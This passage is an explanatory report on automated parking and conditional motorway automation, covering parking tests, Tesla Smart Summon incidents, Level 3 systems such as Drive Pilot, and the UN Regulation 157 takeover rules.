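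If the commuter stops half a metre out from the parked car ahead, her car has to move sideways by 2.3 metres, the width of that car plus the gap. At its tightest turning radius of 4.1 metres, it needs 5.69 metres of backward travel to do this, so she should stop with her rear bumper roughly level with the parked car's.

If she stops at the same point along the road but a full metre out, the sideways distance is 2.8 metres and the formula gives a radius of 3.59 metres, tighter than the car can turn. The car has to pull forward by about half a metre first. If a lorry in front of her prevents that, the car can't reverse into the space in one movement, as it could have from half a metre out.

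Traffic behind the car can also block the manoeuvre. In 30 of the NHTSA trials, a dummy vehicle followed the test car and stopped about two metres behind it, as an impatient driver might. The Tesla did not begin the manoeuvre in six of its ten trials. In the other trials, the cars generally started to reverse and then stopped, often within 30 centimetres of the dummy vehicle. None hit it, but none could park until it moved.

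A bad position can also cause trouble at the end of a manoeuvre. According to Auto-Medienportal's *Schneller in die Lücke* (2021), the German motoring club ADAC found that a BMW 5 Series could creep into a very narrow garage by remote control, but if the car was badly placed, the collision warning went off and it could no longer drive out.

Once the software has a feasible path, it has to make the car follow it. It estimates the car's position from the steering angle and wheel rotation, but small errors grow with distance. A one-degree error in heading puts the car almost 9 centimetres off course after 5 metres. The software therefore keeps comparing the estimate with the planned path and with new readings of the gaps around the car. It can correct the steering, or stop and add another movement. Where the arcs join, the car can't switch from one full lock to the other instantly, so it must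 either pause while the wheels turn or follow a gentler curve that takes up more room.

### How neatly the cars park

In 2015 the American motoring organisation AAA asked four drivers to parallel park five cars. Each driver parked each car five times with a self-parking system and five times without it, according to the Boston.com article *Your car is better at parking than you are* (2015). AAA's *Self-Parking Technology* reports that with the system the drivers hit the kerb 81 per cent less often, used 47 per cent fewer manoeuvres and parked 37 per cent closer to it. Some cars finished too close to the kerb, risking scraped wheels.

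The space was 24 feet (7.3 metres) long, which leaves a 4.3-metre car three metres to spare. That is far more than the manoeuvre requires, so the drivers' extra kerb strikes probably had more to do with steering and judging distance than with a lack of room. The test had only four drivers, so it is weak evidence about motorists in general.

AAA found that the parking systems it tested were 10 per cent faster than its drivers. ADAC tested seven newer cars in 2021 and found that practised drivers were usually faster than any of the systems, some of which took up to two minutes. ADAC's use of skilled drivers and especially tight spaces helps explain the difference.

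NHTSA's researchers were stricter about the final position. The BMW met all their criteria in 38 of 65 trials, the Tesla in 32 of 55 and the Cadillac in 25 of 65. Many of the failures were just untidy parking. The BMW got into the parallel space in about 30 seconds every time, but its tyres stopped about 60 centimetres from the line, over the 30-centimetre limit, which an owner might tolerate. Other failures involved a dummy pedestrian, and these matter much more for deciding whether a driver can stop watching.

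### Who looks for a child behind the car

Parking systems divide the work in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | Who steers? | Who controls speed? | Who looks for children and low obstacles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps the pedals | Car | Driver | Driver, with help from warnings |
| Driver sits inside while the car parks | Car | Car | Driver, with help from the car's sensors |
| Driver stands outside and holds a button | Car | Car | Person outside, with help from the car's sensors |
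| Car parks alone in an equipped garage | Car, guided by the garage | Car, guided by the garage | The garage's sensors |

Ahrens, an engineer at BMW, describes an early generation of systems that took over only the steering and left the pedals to the driver. The driver controls the speed and can stop the car at once, which seems cautious, but she also has to judge how fast to go while the car steers.

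UDV, the accident research department of the German insurers' association, tested several parking aids with 60 people and three types of car. In its *Evaluation of parking assist systems*, only the system that controlled both steering and speed enabled every driver to park without a collision. When drivers kept control of the pedals, some drove in too fast for the warnings to help, because the warnings depended on distance alone. A warning that begins one metre from an obstacle leaves 1.8 seconds before impact when the car is reversing at 2 km/h, but 0.6 seconds at 6 km/h. Full automation did not solve the problem of reversing out of a space, where drivers often hit an obstacle that had suddenly appeared.

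When the car also controls the pedals, the driver only has to watch for mistakes, such as those seen in NHTSA tests. In one scenario, a dummy moved into the front half of a parallel space as the car backed in. The Cadillac detected the space in three of five trials and struck the dummy in all three. The BMW touched the dummy's hand once in five trials. When the dummy entered at the rear instead, neither car hit it in the trials where the car had detected the space.

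Fogle and colleagues don't explain the result, but it fits the geometry of the manoeuvre. The tail goes in first, and the nose then swings sideways towards the kerb. A driver checking over her shoulder or watching the reversing camera may be looking the wrong way as the nose comes round. The dummy was the size of an average adult man, so the tests provide little evidence about small children.

The three cars responded differently when drivers stepped in. Turning the wheel stopped the manoeuvre in all three. Pressing the accelerator cancelled it in the BMW and did nothing in the Cadillac. In the Tesla, it made the car speed up and gave full control back to the driver. Braking stopped every car, but only the Tesla abandoned the manoeuvre. The BMW waited until its system timed out, and the Cadillac's system was still suspended when the test ended after five seconds. Someone who brakes for a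 child and then lifts her foot needs to know whether the car will start moving again. The safer design is to end the manoeuvre whenever the driver brakes and require her to restart it deliberately.

Newer tests of emergency brakes give a better idea of what current sensors can detect. A person reverses the car, and the system brakes if it finds something in the way. ADAC tested ten models in 2025, and four avoided every collision, according to Auto-Medienportal's *Der ADAC sieht Nachholbedarf bei rückwärtigen Notbremsassistenen* (2025). In 2019 no car had managed every task. The Mercedes E 220 performed well in general but missed a child-sized dummy sitting on a ride-on toy car behind it.

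The Mercedes nevertheless scored 90 per cent and a "good" in *Notbremssysteme für Rückwärtsfahrt*, the table of results from the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC. The child on the toy counts as a static obstacle, and static obstacles make up only a fifth of the total. Anyone using such a score to decide whether a driver may look away should consider that single failure before the average. The BYD Seal scored 51.5 per cent, but much of that low score reflects a missing function. save.ch's *Dangerous reversing maneuvers* lists the car as having cross-traffic detection but no emergency brake for reversing.

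A driver who supervises the parking from outside can see a low bollard or a child crouching on her side of the car, and nobody has to squeeze out of a door in a narrow garage. But she can't see the far side, and she has no brake pedal, so she has to release a button to stop the car. ADAC's 2021 test included cars that drivers could operate from a key or a phone. ADAC concluded that people must supervise all such systems throughout, because the systems did not always detect metal bars or high kerbs.

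At Stuttgart Airport, a system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz parks cars without anyone supervising. Germany's motor transport authority approved the Level 4 system for one garage, P6, and for certain S-Class and EQS cars built since July 2022, according to Bosch's *World first*. The driver books a space, leaves the car in a marked drop-off area and starts the process by phone once everyone has got out. The system checks that the route is clear and other technical conditions are met. The driver can leave after receiving a message confirming that the garage has taken control.

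Sensors in the building monitor the route and the area around it, and the car does the manoeuvring. If something is in the way, the car stops and waits. A fixed camera can cover the blind side of a pillar before the car gets there, which a sensor on the bumper can't do. Because the camera doesn't move, engineers can also check its view of every metre of the route. However, each garage needs its own equipment, and the safety of a child in the car's path depends on that equipment working, because no driver is standing by to stop the car.

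### When the car has to cross the car park

Tesla's Smart Summon and its successor, Actually Smart Summon, bring a car out of its bay and across a car park to its owner. Tesla classifies the newer version as Level 2, so the owner has to supervise it. The car stops if she releases a button in the phone app.

The manoeuvre is still slow, but the car now has more to do. It no longer stays beside the space it has just measured, and it may have to pass other vehicles, pedestrians, gates and junctions. Its supervisor may be some distance away, looking at a small screen. If she takes a second to react and the phone connection adds 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 5 km/h travels 1.8 metres before it starts to brake.

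NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2025, covering about 2.6 million cars. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency knew of 16 alleged crashes across the two versions, including several in which the cars failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. Some users had too little time to prevent the crash, even by letting go of the button. Tesla had not reported any of these crashes under the federal reporting order for automated driving, which applies to publicly accessible roads.

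NHTSA had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no reported injuries by the time it closed the case on 3 April 2026. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), 142 of the incidents came from Tesla's records and 17 from complaints to the agency, so a count based on complaints alone would have missed nearly nine in ten.

Most impacts were with parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards. They typically happened early in a session, near where the driver had left the car. The user often couldn't see all around the car as it made its first movements, such as reversing close to a kerb.

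In two crashes, snow covered the forward cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. The blockage was visible in the video on the users' phones, but neither user stopped the car. The users and the software relied on the same cameras, so the snow obstructed the view for both. A user is a better safeguard if she can see the car directly.

Tesla sent out six software updates that improved how its cars detected blocked cameras and responded to moving gates. NHTSA then closed the investigation because incidents were infrequent and minor, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect. It said incidents occurred in a fraction of 1 per cent of "millions" of sessions. If there were two million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600.

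That is a respectable record for a supervised system. By the calculation used earlier for parking manoeuvres, two million sessions without an injury would imply, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate below 1.5 injuries per million sessions, if every injury was reported. As with supervised driving on the road, though, the record doesn't show how often a person prevented a collision.

Manufacturers can extend the task more cautiously by fixing the route. Škoda's *Einfaches Parkieren* describes a function that repeats a parking manoeuvre of up to 50 metres in a familiar place, such as the owner's home. The car still has to detect a bicycle left in the drive, but it does not have to find a way across an unfamiliar car park.

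### BYD's promise to pay

In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised customers that it would pay for repairs, damage to other people's property and compensation for injuries if a malfunction or algorithm error in its automated parking system caused an accident, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *China’s BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025). Owners can contact BYD directly instead of claiming on their own insurance, as newmobility.news' *In China BYD lets your car park itself* (2025) explains. The parking function was available only on cars with the B or C version of BYD's God's Eye system, which the company fits to its more expensive models.

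BYD calls the parking function "L4-level" in a statement quoted in Electrek's *BYD is the first to unlock L4 smart parking*. At Level 4 the person has no duty to watch, so most collisions during the manoeuvre ought to count as the system's failures. The promise is worded more narrowly. If the sensors missed a child's scooter lying behind the car, an owner would call that an error, but a company could argue that the sensors had worked as designed and that the scooter was too low for them to detect.

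A guarantee gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent collisions, but it can be cheap to honour even if the system still causes some. If one parking session in 10,000 caused €1,000 of damage, the average cost would be 10 cents a session, or €73 a year for someone who used the system twice a day. BYD may expect some collisions and have decided it can afford to pay for them. To judge how well the system parks, a regulator would need to know how many claims BYD has paid and refused, and how many sessions those claims came from.

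## Motorway driving: bringing the car to the place where automation can start

A driver who wants her car to park itself can stop beside the space and wait while the software determines the car's position. To start a motorway system, she has to drive through moving traffic to a stretch of road where the system can operate, then hand over control at speed.

### The first fourteen minutes

All the driving the commuter did before she pressed the button at 8.14, from the town streets to the merge, is outside the domain of every Level 3 system compared below.

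Merging takes only a few seconds, but it is a demanding task for unsupervised software. Suppose a driver enters a 250-metre acceleration lane at 50 km/h to join traffic moving at 100 km/h. If she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, she needs seven seconds and about 145 metres to match its speed. The remaining 105 metres give her just under four seconds to move into a gap. She has to predict whether the driver alongside will ease off, while that driver tries to predict what she will do. If nobody makes room and she stops at the end of the lane, she has to join fast traffic from a standstill.

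Even after merging, the driver may not be able to turn the automation on. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which was limited to 40 mph (65 km/h) in the United States, also required slow traffic, which a driver can't control. When traffic was light, its owner might drive the whole way to work without being able to use it.

### What the car checks

Drive Pilot would not start until a long list of conditions held. The main ones in Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the manual for American owners, are these:

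| Subject | Conditions for starting |
|---|---|
| Road | An approved motorway with separate carriageways, at least two lanes and visible markings; no tunnel, roadworks or reported hazard ahead |
| Traffic | Speed no higher than 40 mph; a suitable distance to the vehicle in front; no crash scene, no pedestrians near the lane, no emergency vehicle with its siren or lights on |
| Weather and light | No darkness, low temperatures, rain or snow that would prevent use |
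| Car | Clean, undamaged sensors; working navigation and internet connection; enough range; washer fluid; bonnet and boot closed; mirrors unfolded; no roof rack or trailer |
| Driver | Head and both eyes visible to a camera; wheel and pedals within reach; no braking, hard acceleration or large steering movements |

The car presumably needs washer fluid because one of its cameras looks through the windscreen, which has to stay clean while the car is moving. Very dark or polarised sunglasses can prevent the automation from starting because they hide the driver's eyes from the driver-facing camera. Anything that uses the car's diagnostics socket, possibly including an insurer's tracking device, can also prevent it from starting.

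The system is available only when all the conditions hold at once, which happens less often than any one of them holds. If six conditions each held 90 per cent of the time and varied independently, all six would hold only 53 per cent of the time. Real conditions are not independent, and sometimes this reduces availability further. For example, rain can cause the slow traffic that the system needs but also rule the system out.

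White lamps on two steering wheel buttons show that Drive Pilot is available, and the driver presses either button or both. A pulsating turquoise light then shows that the system is starting. This can take a few seconds while the car adjusts its speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, and Mercedes-Benz's *Steering Wheel Light Information* tells the driver to remain in control until the system has finished starting. When the turquoise light becomes steady, the car is driving. The driver also has to confirm a message on the display.

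If the conditions are not all met in time, the lights pulse red, a tone sounds and she keeps driving. If she presses a button when the lamps are not white, the display explains why they aren't. It also shows the maximum distance the system can drive before a tunnel or another obstacle prevents its use, which helps her decide whether a report is worth opening.

This sequence is weakest during the few seconds of pulsating turquoise, when she has pressed the button but is still the driver. Only the pulsing distinguishes this state from the one in which she may look away.

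In Honda's system for the Japanese Legend saloon, the driver first uses a Level 2 function that lets her take her hands off the wheel while she watches the road. When the car meets congestion, the Level 3 function takes over automatically and announces the change with a sound, lights and a message, according to Honda's *Traffic Jam Pilot*. The lamp on the steering wheel is blue in both modes. In the Level 3 mode, lamps above the navigation screen and on the glovebox also turn blue, according to Honda's press information (2021). A driver who glances only at the wheel therefore can't tell whether she has to watch the road. Drive Pilot's button seems safer because the driver has to start the Level 3 mode deliberately.

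Honda's system starts at about 30 km/h or less but keeps driving until about 50 km/h. This gap lets the car keep driving itself when traffic in a jam briefly speeds up. If traffic swings between 25 and 45 km/h, a system that started and stopped at 30 would hand control back to the driver at every surge.

### Where the Level 3 systems worked

The next table compares the American Drive Pilot and Honda's system with three others and a faster German version of Drive Pilot. The German figures come from Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) and aeemobility's *Mercedes-Benz*. The latter adds that the car keeps to the right-hand lane and follows another vehicle. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* gives the conditions for Personal Pilot L3, and its weather limits come from BMWBlog, an enthusiasts' site. The Chinese entries are based on reports by China Daily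 and Xinhua (2025) of the industry ministry's December 2025 approvals.

| System | Speed | Roads | Traffic, weather and light | On sale in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot, Japan | Starts at about 30 km/h or less, ends at about 50 km/h | Most expressways, but not sharp bends, toll gates or service areas | Congestion, with vehicles ahead and behind; no heavy rain, snow, thick fog or strong glare | No; Honda has stopped making the car |
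| Drive Pilot, United States | Up to 65 km/h | Approved motorways in California and Nevada | Heavy traffic; clear daylight | No |
| Drive Pilot, Germany | Up to 95 km/h | All 13,191 km of Autobahn, right-hand lane | Behind a suitable vehicle; good weather | Being withdrawn |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany | Up to 60 km/h | Motorways with separate carriageways, but not roadworks | Day or night; no rain; at least 3°C | No |
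| Changan, China | Up to 50 km/h | Designated expressways in Chongqing | Traffic jams | Pilot only |
| Arcfox, China | Up to 80 km/h | Parts of three expressway routes in Beijing | No congestion requirement reported | Pilot only |

None of these cars changes lanes by itself in Level 3 mode. A Drive Pilot user who wants to overtake has to do it herself and then start the system again.

The German Drive Pilot is the only entry whose status is unclear. In April 2026 S&P Global, a business research company, described the BMW and Mercedes-Benz systems as still on the market in "very limited availability". It expected Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS during the year. BMW has since left its system out of the revised 7 Series.

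The Chinese approvals are also narrower than some of the announcements suggest. The Beijing government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) presented the city's first Level 3 number plates as a step from testing to "official mass production", but only three cars received them. According to Particle.news' *Changan Deepal Gets China's First L3 Number Plate*, the permits cover controlled pilots, not retail sales. An approval limited to named roads is of little use to people who live elsewhere, but it sets a strict domain, because engineers can drive every metre of the Chongqing inner ring before a customer does.

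### A 45-minute commute

Suppose another commuter has an ordinary drive of 45 minutes each way, partly in a jam. One Level 3 system works only in congestion, while another also works in free-flowing traffic, at up to 130 km/h.

| Part of the journey | Minutes | Congestion-only system | 130 km/h system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Slip road, merging and settling in a lane | 2 | 0 | 0 |
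| Free-flowing motorway | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Congested motorway | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exit and streets to work | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **45** | **8 (18%)** | **27 (60%)** |

The eight congested minutes are the easiest to automate, because a slow car can stop quickly. In the other 19 minutes, the car is moving faster, so its sensors have to recognise a stationary car or a fallen ladder from much further away. The manufacturer avoids most of this work by limiting the system to congestion, but the driver loses 70 per cent of the minutes they could have spent reading.

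Automating even the easy minutes of a drive takes a lot of work. Honda ran about 10 million simulations and drove 1.3 million kilometres on Japanese motorways. It fitted five radar sensors, which measure distance with radio waves, five lidar sensors, which use laser light, and two forward cameras. It also duplicated the brakes, the steering and the power supply. Honda concluded that the system would not itself cause accidents and could halve injury accidents in motorway jams. The road testing covered about 0.8 million miles, roughly a fifth of the injury-free distance calculated earlier from the American injury rate. That is too little to establish the conclusion alone, so it depends mostly on the simulations.

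The congestion-only system looks even worse when the jam is not continuous. If the eight minutes come in three separate stretches, and the driver loses a minute of each to starting the system and finding her place on the page, she gets five minutes of reading. If the system also doesn't work in rain, and it rains on one working day in four, her average falls below four minutes.

Whether the system is worth having also depends on its price, which for Drive Pilot was €5,950 in Germany. A driver who commutes on 220 days a year and uses the system for all eight minutes each way gets about 59 hours of use a year. Over four years, that costs roughly €25 an hour. At 27 minutes each way, it would cost about €7.50 an hour. Many people would pay €7.50 an hour to read or answer messages in the car, but fewer would pay €25.

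The German Drive Pilot let drivers accept a lower speed in exchange for time to do other things. Lorries on the Autobahn have a general limit of 80 km/h, so a car that stays in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle will often travel at about 85 or 90. If the commuter normally drives the 38 free-flowing kilometres of her journey at 120 km/h, they take her 19 minutes. At 90 km/h they take just over 25, so she reaches work six minutes later but has had 33 minutes to herself. That is worthwhile for someone with a report to finish, although most S-Class buyers probably want to drive faster.

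### Why carmakers retreated

In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot in the United States. Low speeds, restricted conditions and geographical boundaries had reduced demand, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* notes that owners had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation, which would require it to certify a Level 3 system state by state.

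Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said that demand was too low for the company to make a profit. BMWBlog gives the price of Personal Pilot L3 as €5,110, against €1,450 for the Level 2 system in the newer iX3. Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. S&P Global attributes that decision to high cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited interest from customers.

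The development costs help explain why weak demand was fatal. According to a McKinsey survey cited by Reuters, developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. A manufacturer that earned $6,000 from each sale and had no other costs would need 250,000 buyers to recover $1.5 billion. Sensors and duplicate parts would take a good share of that price, so the real number would be higher. The S-Class and the 7 Series each sell tens of thousands a year, and only some of their buyers would choose the option.

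Reuters quotes John Krafcik, the former head of the driverless taxi company Waymo, who thinks that both carmakers and customers have found "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". That is a fair judgment of the systems customers could buy, but those were expensive options on luxury saloons and worked mainly in slow traffic, so their sales are weak evidence about a system that works at 130 km/h in a cheaper car.

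Ford plans to offer a Level 3 system on affordable electric models from 2028, and General Motors and Honda have also announced plans for Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz is working on one for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would cover the whole motorway part of the commute, not just the traffic jams.

Volkswagen's most immediate plans for Level 3 driving are in China. According to Global Times (2026), its Chinese business has a permit to test the technology on roads in Hefei and aims to have it ready by 2027. A joint venture with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics is due to deliver Volkswagen's first Level 3 functions as early as the second half of that year. Much work remains between a test permit and a product, but the ministry is working on a second batch of pilot approvals, and China's new mandatory standards set out the requirements companies will have to meet.

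A higher speed improves the commute calculation but makes the engineering harder. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters that a Level 3 car has to keep driving for at least six seconds while it waits for the driver to take over. At 130 km/h, it travels 217 metres in that time. He thinks it makes more sense for regulators to aim at Level 4 in conditions broad enough to be useful. A company whose car can already drive itself for that long has done part of the work for Level 4, though driving for a few more seconds is much easier than stopping safely in every situation.

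### More roads, with the driver watching

For now, most of these companies are focusing on Level 2. BMW offered the clearest comparison because for a time it sold both levels in one car. In the 7 Series described in BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving*, the Level 3 system let the driver read at up to 60 km/h. The Level 2 system worked at up to 130 km/h, could change lanes and allowed hands-free driving, but the driver had to keep watching the road.

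Mercedes-Benz is extending Level 2 further with two systems, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. One drives from door to door in town under supervision, and the other drives hands-free on approved motorways at up to 85 mph. The motorway system can overtake, handle merges and take exits. Selected customers in California can try both from December 2026, and they are due in the rest of the US in spring 2027.

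Level 2 includes merging, which the Level 3 systems leave to the driver, because the driver of a Level 2 car is still watching the road. If the car misjudges a gap, the manufacturer relies on the driver to correct it, so the software can attempt manoeuvres it does not perform reliably enough to do unsupervised. The manufacturer can also leave out some expensive parts. According to WardsAuto, the new Mercedes-Benz system lacks the full set of duplicate steering, braking and power systems that would keep a car under control after a failure.

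Mercedes-Benz presents these duplicates as the main addition needed to make the system Level 3. That seems optimistic, because duplicate brakes protect against brake failure but don't help if the software misses a pedestrian. The company would still have to show that the car can drive safely without anyone correcting it.

On the 45-minute commute, a door-to-door Level 2 system might steer for 43 minutes, but the driver could not read during any of them. The congestion-only Level 3 system drives for eight minutes, and she can read throughout. Level 2 will look better in an advertisement that gives the number of automated minutes, but a driver who wants to work in the car needs minutes in which she may look away. Level 2 can still make a long drive less tiring, although watching a car that seldom makes mistakes has its own dangers.

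S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030. Level 2 systems are cheaper, suit more models, and leave responsibility for the driving with the customer.

### Lorries that start from a depot

The owner of a private car has to drive it to the motorway, but a freight company can divide the journey between different drivers and build a place for them to exchange the load.

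In the usual plan, a person drives a lorry from the warehouse to a depot near the motorway and uncouples the trailer. Staff attach it to an automated lorry, check the tyres, lights and load, and clean the sensors. The automated lorry drives to a depot near another city, where a second person collects the trailer and takes it through town. Nobody has to take control of a moving vehicle, because every change of driver happens while the vehicles are parked at a depot. But the automated lorry has no one in the cab to take over during the trip, so it needs a Level 4 system.

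The American company Aurora began carrying freight this way between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, without a human driver. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the lorry, but Aurora said the observer was not there to drive.

The plan works best over long distances. American rules let a lorry driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off duty. A 1,000-mile trip at 60 mph takes nearly 17 hours of driving, so one person needs about 27 hours, including the break. An automated lorry that loses half an hour at each of two depots needs fewer than 18. Dallas to Houston is only about 240 miles, which one person can drive in four hours, and the two exchanges would add an hour. The company may still save on wages, but the short route is more useful as a place to show that the system works.

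Starting from a depot doesn't avoid the slip road, either. Unless the depot opens directly onto the motorway, the automated lorry has to drive the local roads between them and then merge, both of which the commuter did herself. A loaded lorry accelerating at 0.4 metres per second squared needs about 375 metres to go from 50 to 80 km/h, so on a 250-metre acceleration lane it has to merge below 80 km/h and depend on other drivers to make room. A freight company can at least choose a depot near a long, straight slip road and test that one merge thousands of times.

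### Cars that arrive by remote control

In remote delivery, a person at a desk drives an empty car to the customer by video link, using a steering wheel and pedals. The customer gets in and drives it herself. At the end of her trip she gets out wherever she is, and a remote driver takes the car away, so she doesn't have to look for a parking space.

The Berlin company Vay has rented out cars this way in Las Vegas since 2024. Germany has permitted remote driving on public roads since December 2025 under rules it is trying out for five years.

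A remote driver at a desk brings the car to the customer, who then drives it from the driver's seat, so the car doesn't need to drive itself at all. The savings come from using little of the remote driver's time per customer, whereas a taxi driver has to stay for the whole trip. If delivering and removing a car takes 15 minutes in total, one remote driver can serve four customers an hour, however long each of them keeps the car.

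Remote driving requires a good video connection along the entire route. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds between the camera and the screen lets the car move 2.8 metres before the remote driver sees the image. If the connection is lost, the car has to be able to stop safely without her.

A remote driver could also take a car through town and onto the motorway, where the automated system would take over. She would have to merge using the video link at about 100 km/h, and at that speed the car travels 5.6 metres during the same delay.

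## Calling the driver back, and stopping when nobody answers

If the commuter had entered her destination, the motorway system had her exit on its route from 8.14, so it could call her back at 8.38 with a couple of kilometres to spare. It could not have predicted a cloudburst or a failed steering motor. A system that lets the driver look away has to handle all three, with very different amounts of warning.

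In countries that apply it, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what the system must do when a Level 3 car is keeping its lane on a motorway at up to 130 km/h. It separates planned events, such as the end of the motorway, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling from a lorry. It has separate rules for faults and for drivers who fall asleep or undo their seat belts.

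### What ends an automated stretch

| Cause | What detects it | Usual notice | What the car must do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | Map and satellite positioning | Minutes | Drive normally, and be able to stop before the exit |
| Weather, roadworks, missing lane lines | Sensors, sometimes traffic reports | Anything from minutes to a few seconds | Slow down to suit the conditions and avoid whatever is in the way |
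| Driver asleep, unbuckled or out of the seat | Cabin camera, belt and seat sensors | None needed, as the car can still drive | Drive normally |
| Fault in the car | Continuous self-checks | None | Drive on with the remaining equipment, or stop |

For a planned exit, the regulation requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if she never answers. At 90 km/h, the car travels 250 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to respond, and another 78 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, so the latest legal moment for the request is about 330 metres before the exit. A request two kilometres before the exit gives the commuter 80 seconds. She loses a minute of reading, but has time to take in the traffic around her. Maps go out of date, so the cameras still have to look for signs that the motorway is ending.

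A traffic report can make roadworks almost as predictable as a planned exit. At 130 km/h, a report received 3 kilometres before the roadworks gives 83 seconds' notice, while a sensor that detects the cones at 150 metres gives four. Doubling the sensor's range would add only another four seconds, so for this kind of event a good data connection helps more than a better camera, as long as somebody has reported the roadworks.

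Rain usually builds gradually. Mut, Sauter and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, object that the usual concept of a domain has only an inside and an outside, with no procedure for a system that gradually loses its abilities. The United Nations regulation partly provides one by tying speed to detection range, the distance at which the sensors reliably recognise a target. A manufacturer may set a maximum speed of 60 km/h only if the range is at least 46 metres. The minimum rises to 75 metres for 90 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. If spray cuts the range from 150 metres to 80, the same scale allows about 93 km/h, and the car can slow down without involving the driver. It has to call her back if the rain itself is outside the domain, or if slowing down is no longer enough.

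A car can measure its sensors' range only when there is something to detect. On an empty road, a working sensor detects no more than a blind one. In the regulation's example of a self-check, the system confirms that it has detected at least one object at the full declared distance since starting, but mud may cover the lens later in the drive. Engineers can improve on this by checking how far away the car first detects mapped road signs and bridges.

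Faults happen without warning. After most of them, including the loss of a single sensor, the system must issue a takeover request at once and keep driving, which it can do only if it has backup equipment. A car pointing one degree off course at 130 km/h drifts 63 centimetres sideways every second. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side, so without working steering it would start to leave the lane in less than 1.5 seconds.

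After a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure or the failure of the brakes, the power supply or an essential control unit, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting for the driver. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, describes a car that loses its main power source and then the backup. The automated system can no longer drive, so the car stops in its path, which is better than rolling on until it runs out of momentum or hits something.

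### Checking that the driver can answer

A takeover request is useless if the driver has climbed into the back. Under the United Nations rules, the system must issue a request if she is out of her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt.

Sleep is harder to detect. The system must have found at least two separate signs in the previous 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. Otherwise it must warn her immediately, and if she doesn't respond properly within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

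A driver who dozes off just after giving both signs could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request begins. The car need not begin stopping for at least another ten seconds, and at 130 km/h it will by then have travelled two kilometres since the driver fell asleep. The nap does no harm while the car stays within its domain. The danger is that the car reaches unreported roadworks while the driver is asleep. It will issue a request as soon as it detects them, but the driver will spend part of the ten seconds waking up.

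A driver absorbed in reading a report passes these checks, since she only has to be able to answer. The system waits until she takes the wheel to check whether she is watching the road.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

The system has to keep driving after it issues a request. It may slow down, but it may stop the car only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request started unless there is a severe failure. Manufacturers can allow the driver more time.

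The next table compares the distance a car covers in ten seconds with the minimum detection range for its speed. The range at 95 km/h lies between two of the regulation's values. The last column assumes that a stationary obstacle appears at the edge of that range and that the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the rate on which the regulation's figures are based.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Minimum detection range | Time to reach the obstacle | Time left before the car must brake |
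|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 2.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 82.5 m | 3.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 4.2 s | 0.5 s |

At 130 km/h, a car that only called its driver would hit the obstacle just over four seconds into the ten she has to take over. To stop in time, it has to start braking within half a second, before she has looked up from the page. The car must therefore handle by itself any hazard it first detects ahead.

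This explains why the regulation lists a falling load among the events that call for a takeover request. Although the driver can't help as the load lands, she is needed once the car has stopped behind it and someone has to decide how to get past.

Better sensors wouldn't change the conclusion much. The car would have to recognise the obstacle 524 metres away, three and a half times the minimum range, to give the driver her full ten seconds and still be able to stop at 4 metres per second squared if she ignored the request.

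The United Nations has a separate procedure for sudden danger, called the emergency manoeuvre. It applies when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent a collision. The car may then brake as hard as it can or swerve, but it may cross into another lane only if its sensors cover enough of the surroundings to show that this is safe. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the car may delay switching it off until the danger has passed. Afterwards the system carries on driving, so the car can make an emergency stop and set off again without the driver's help.

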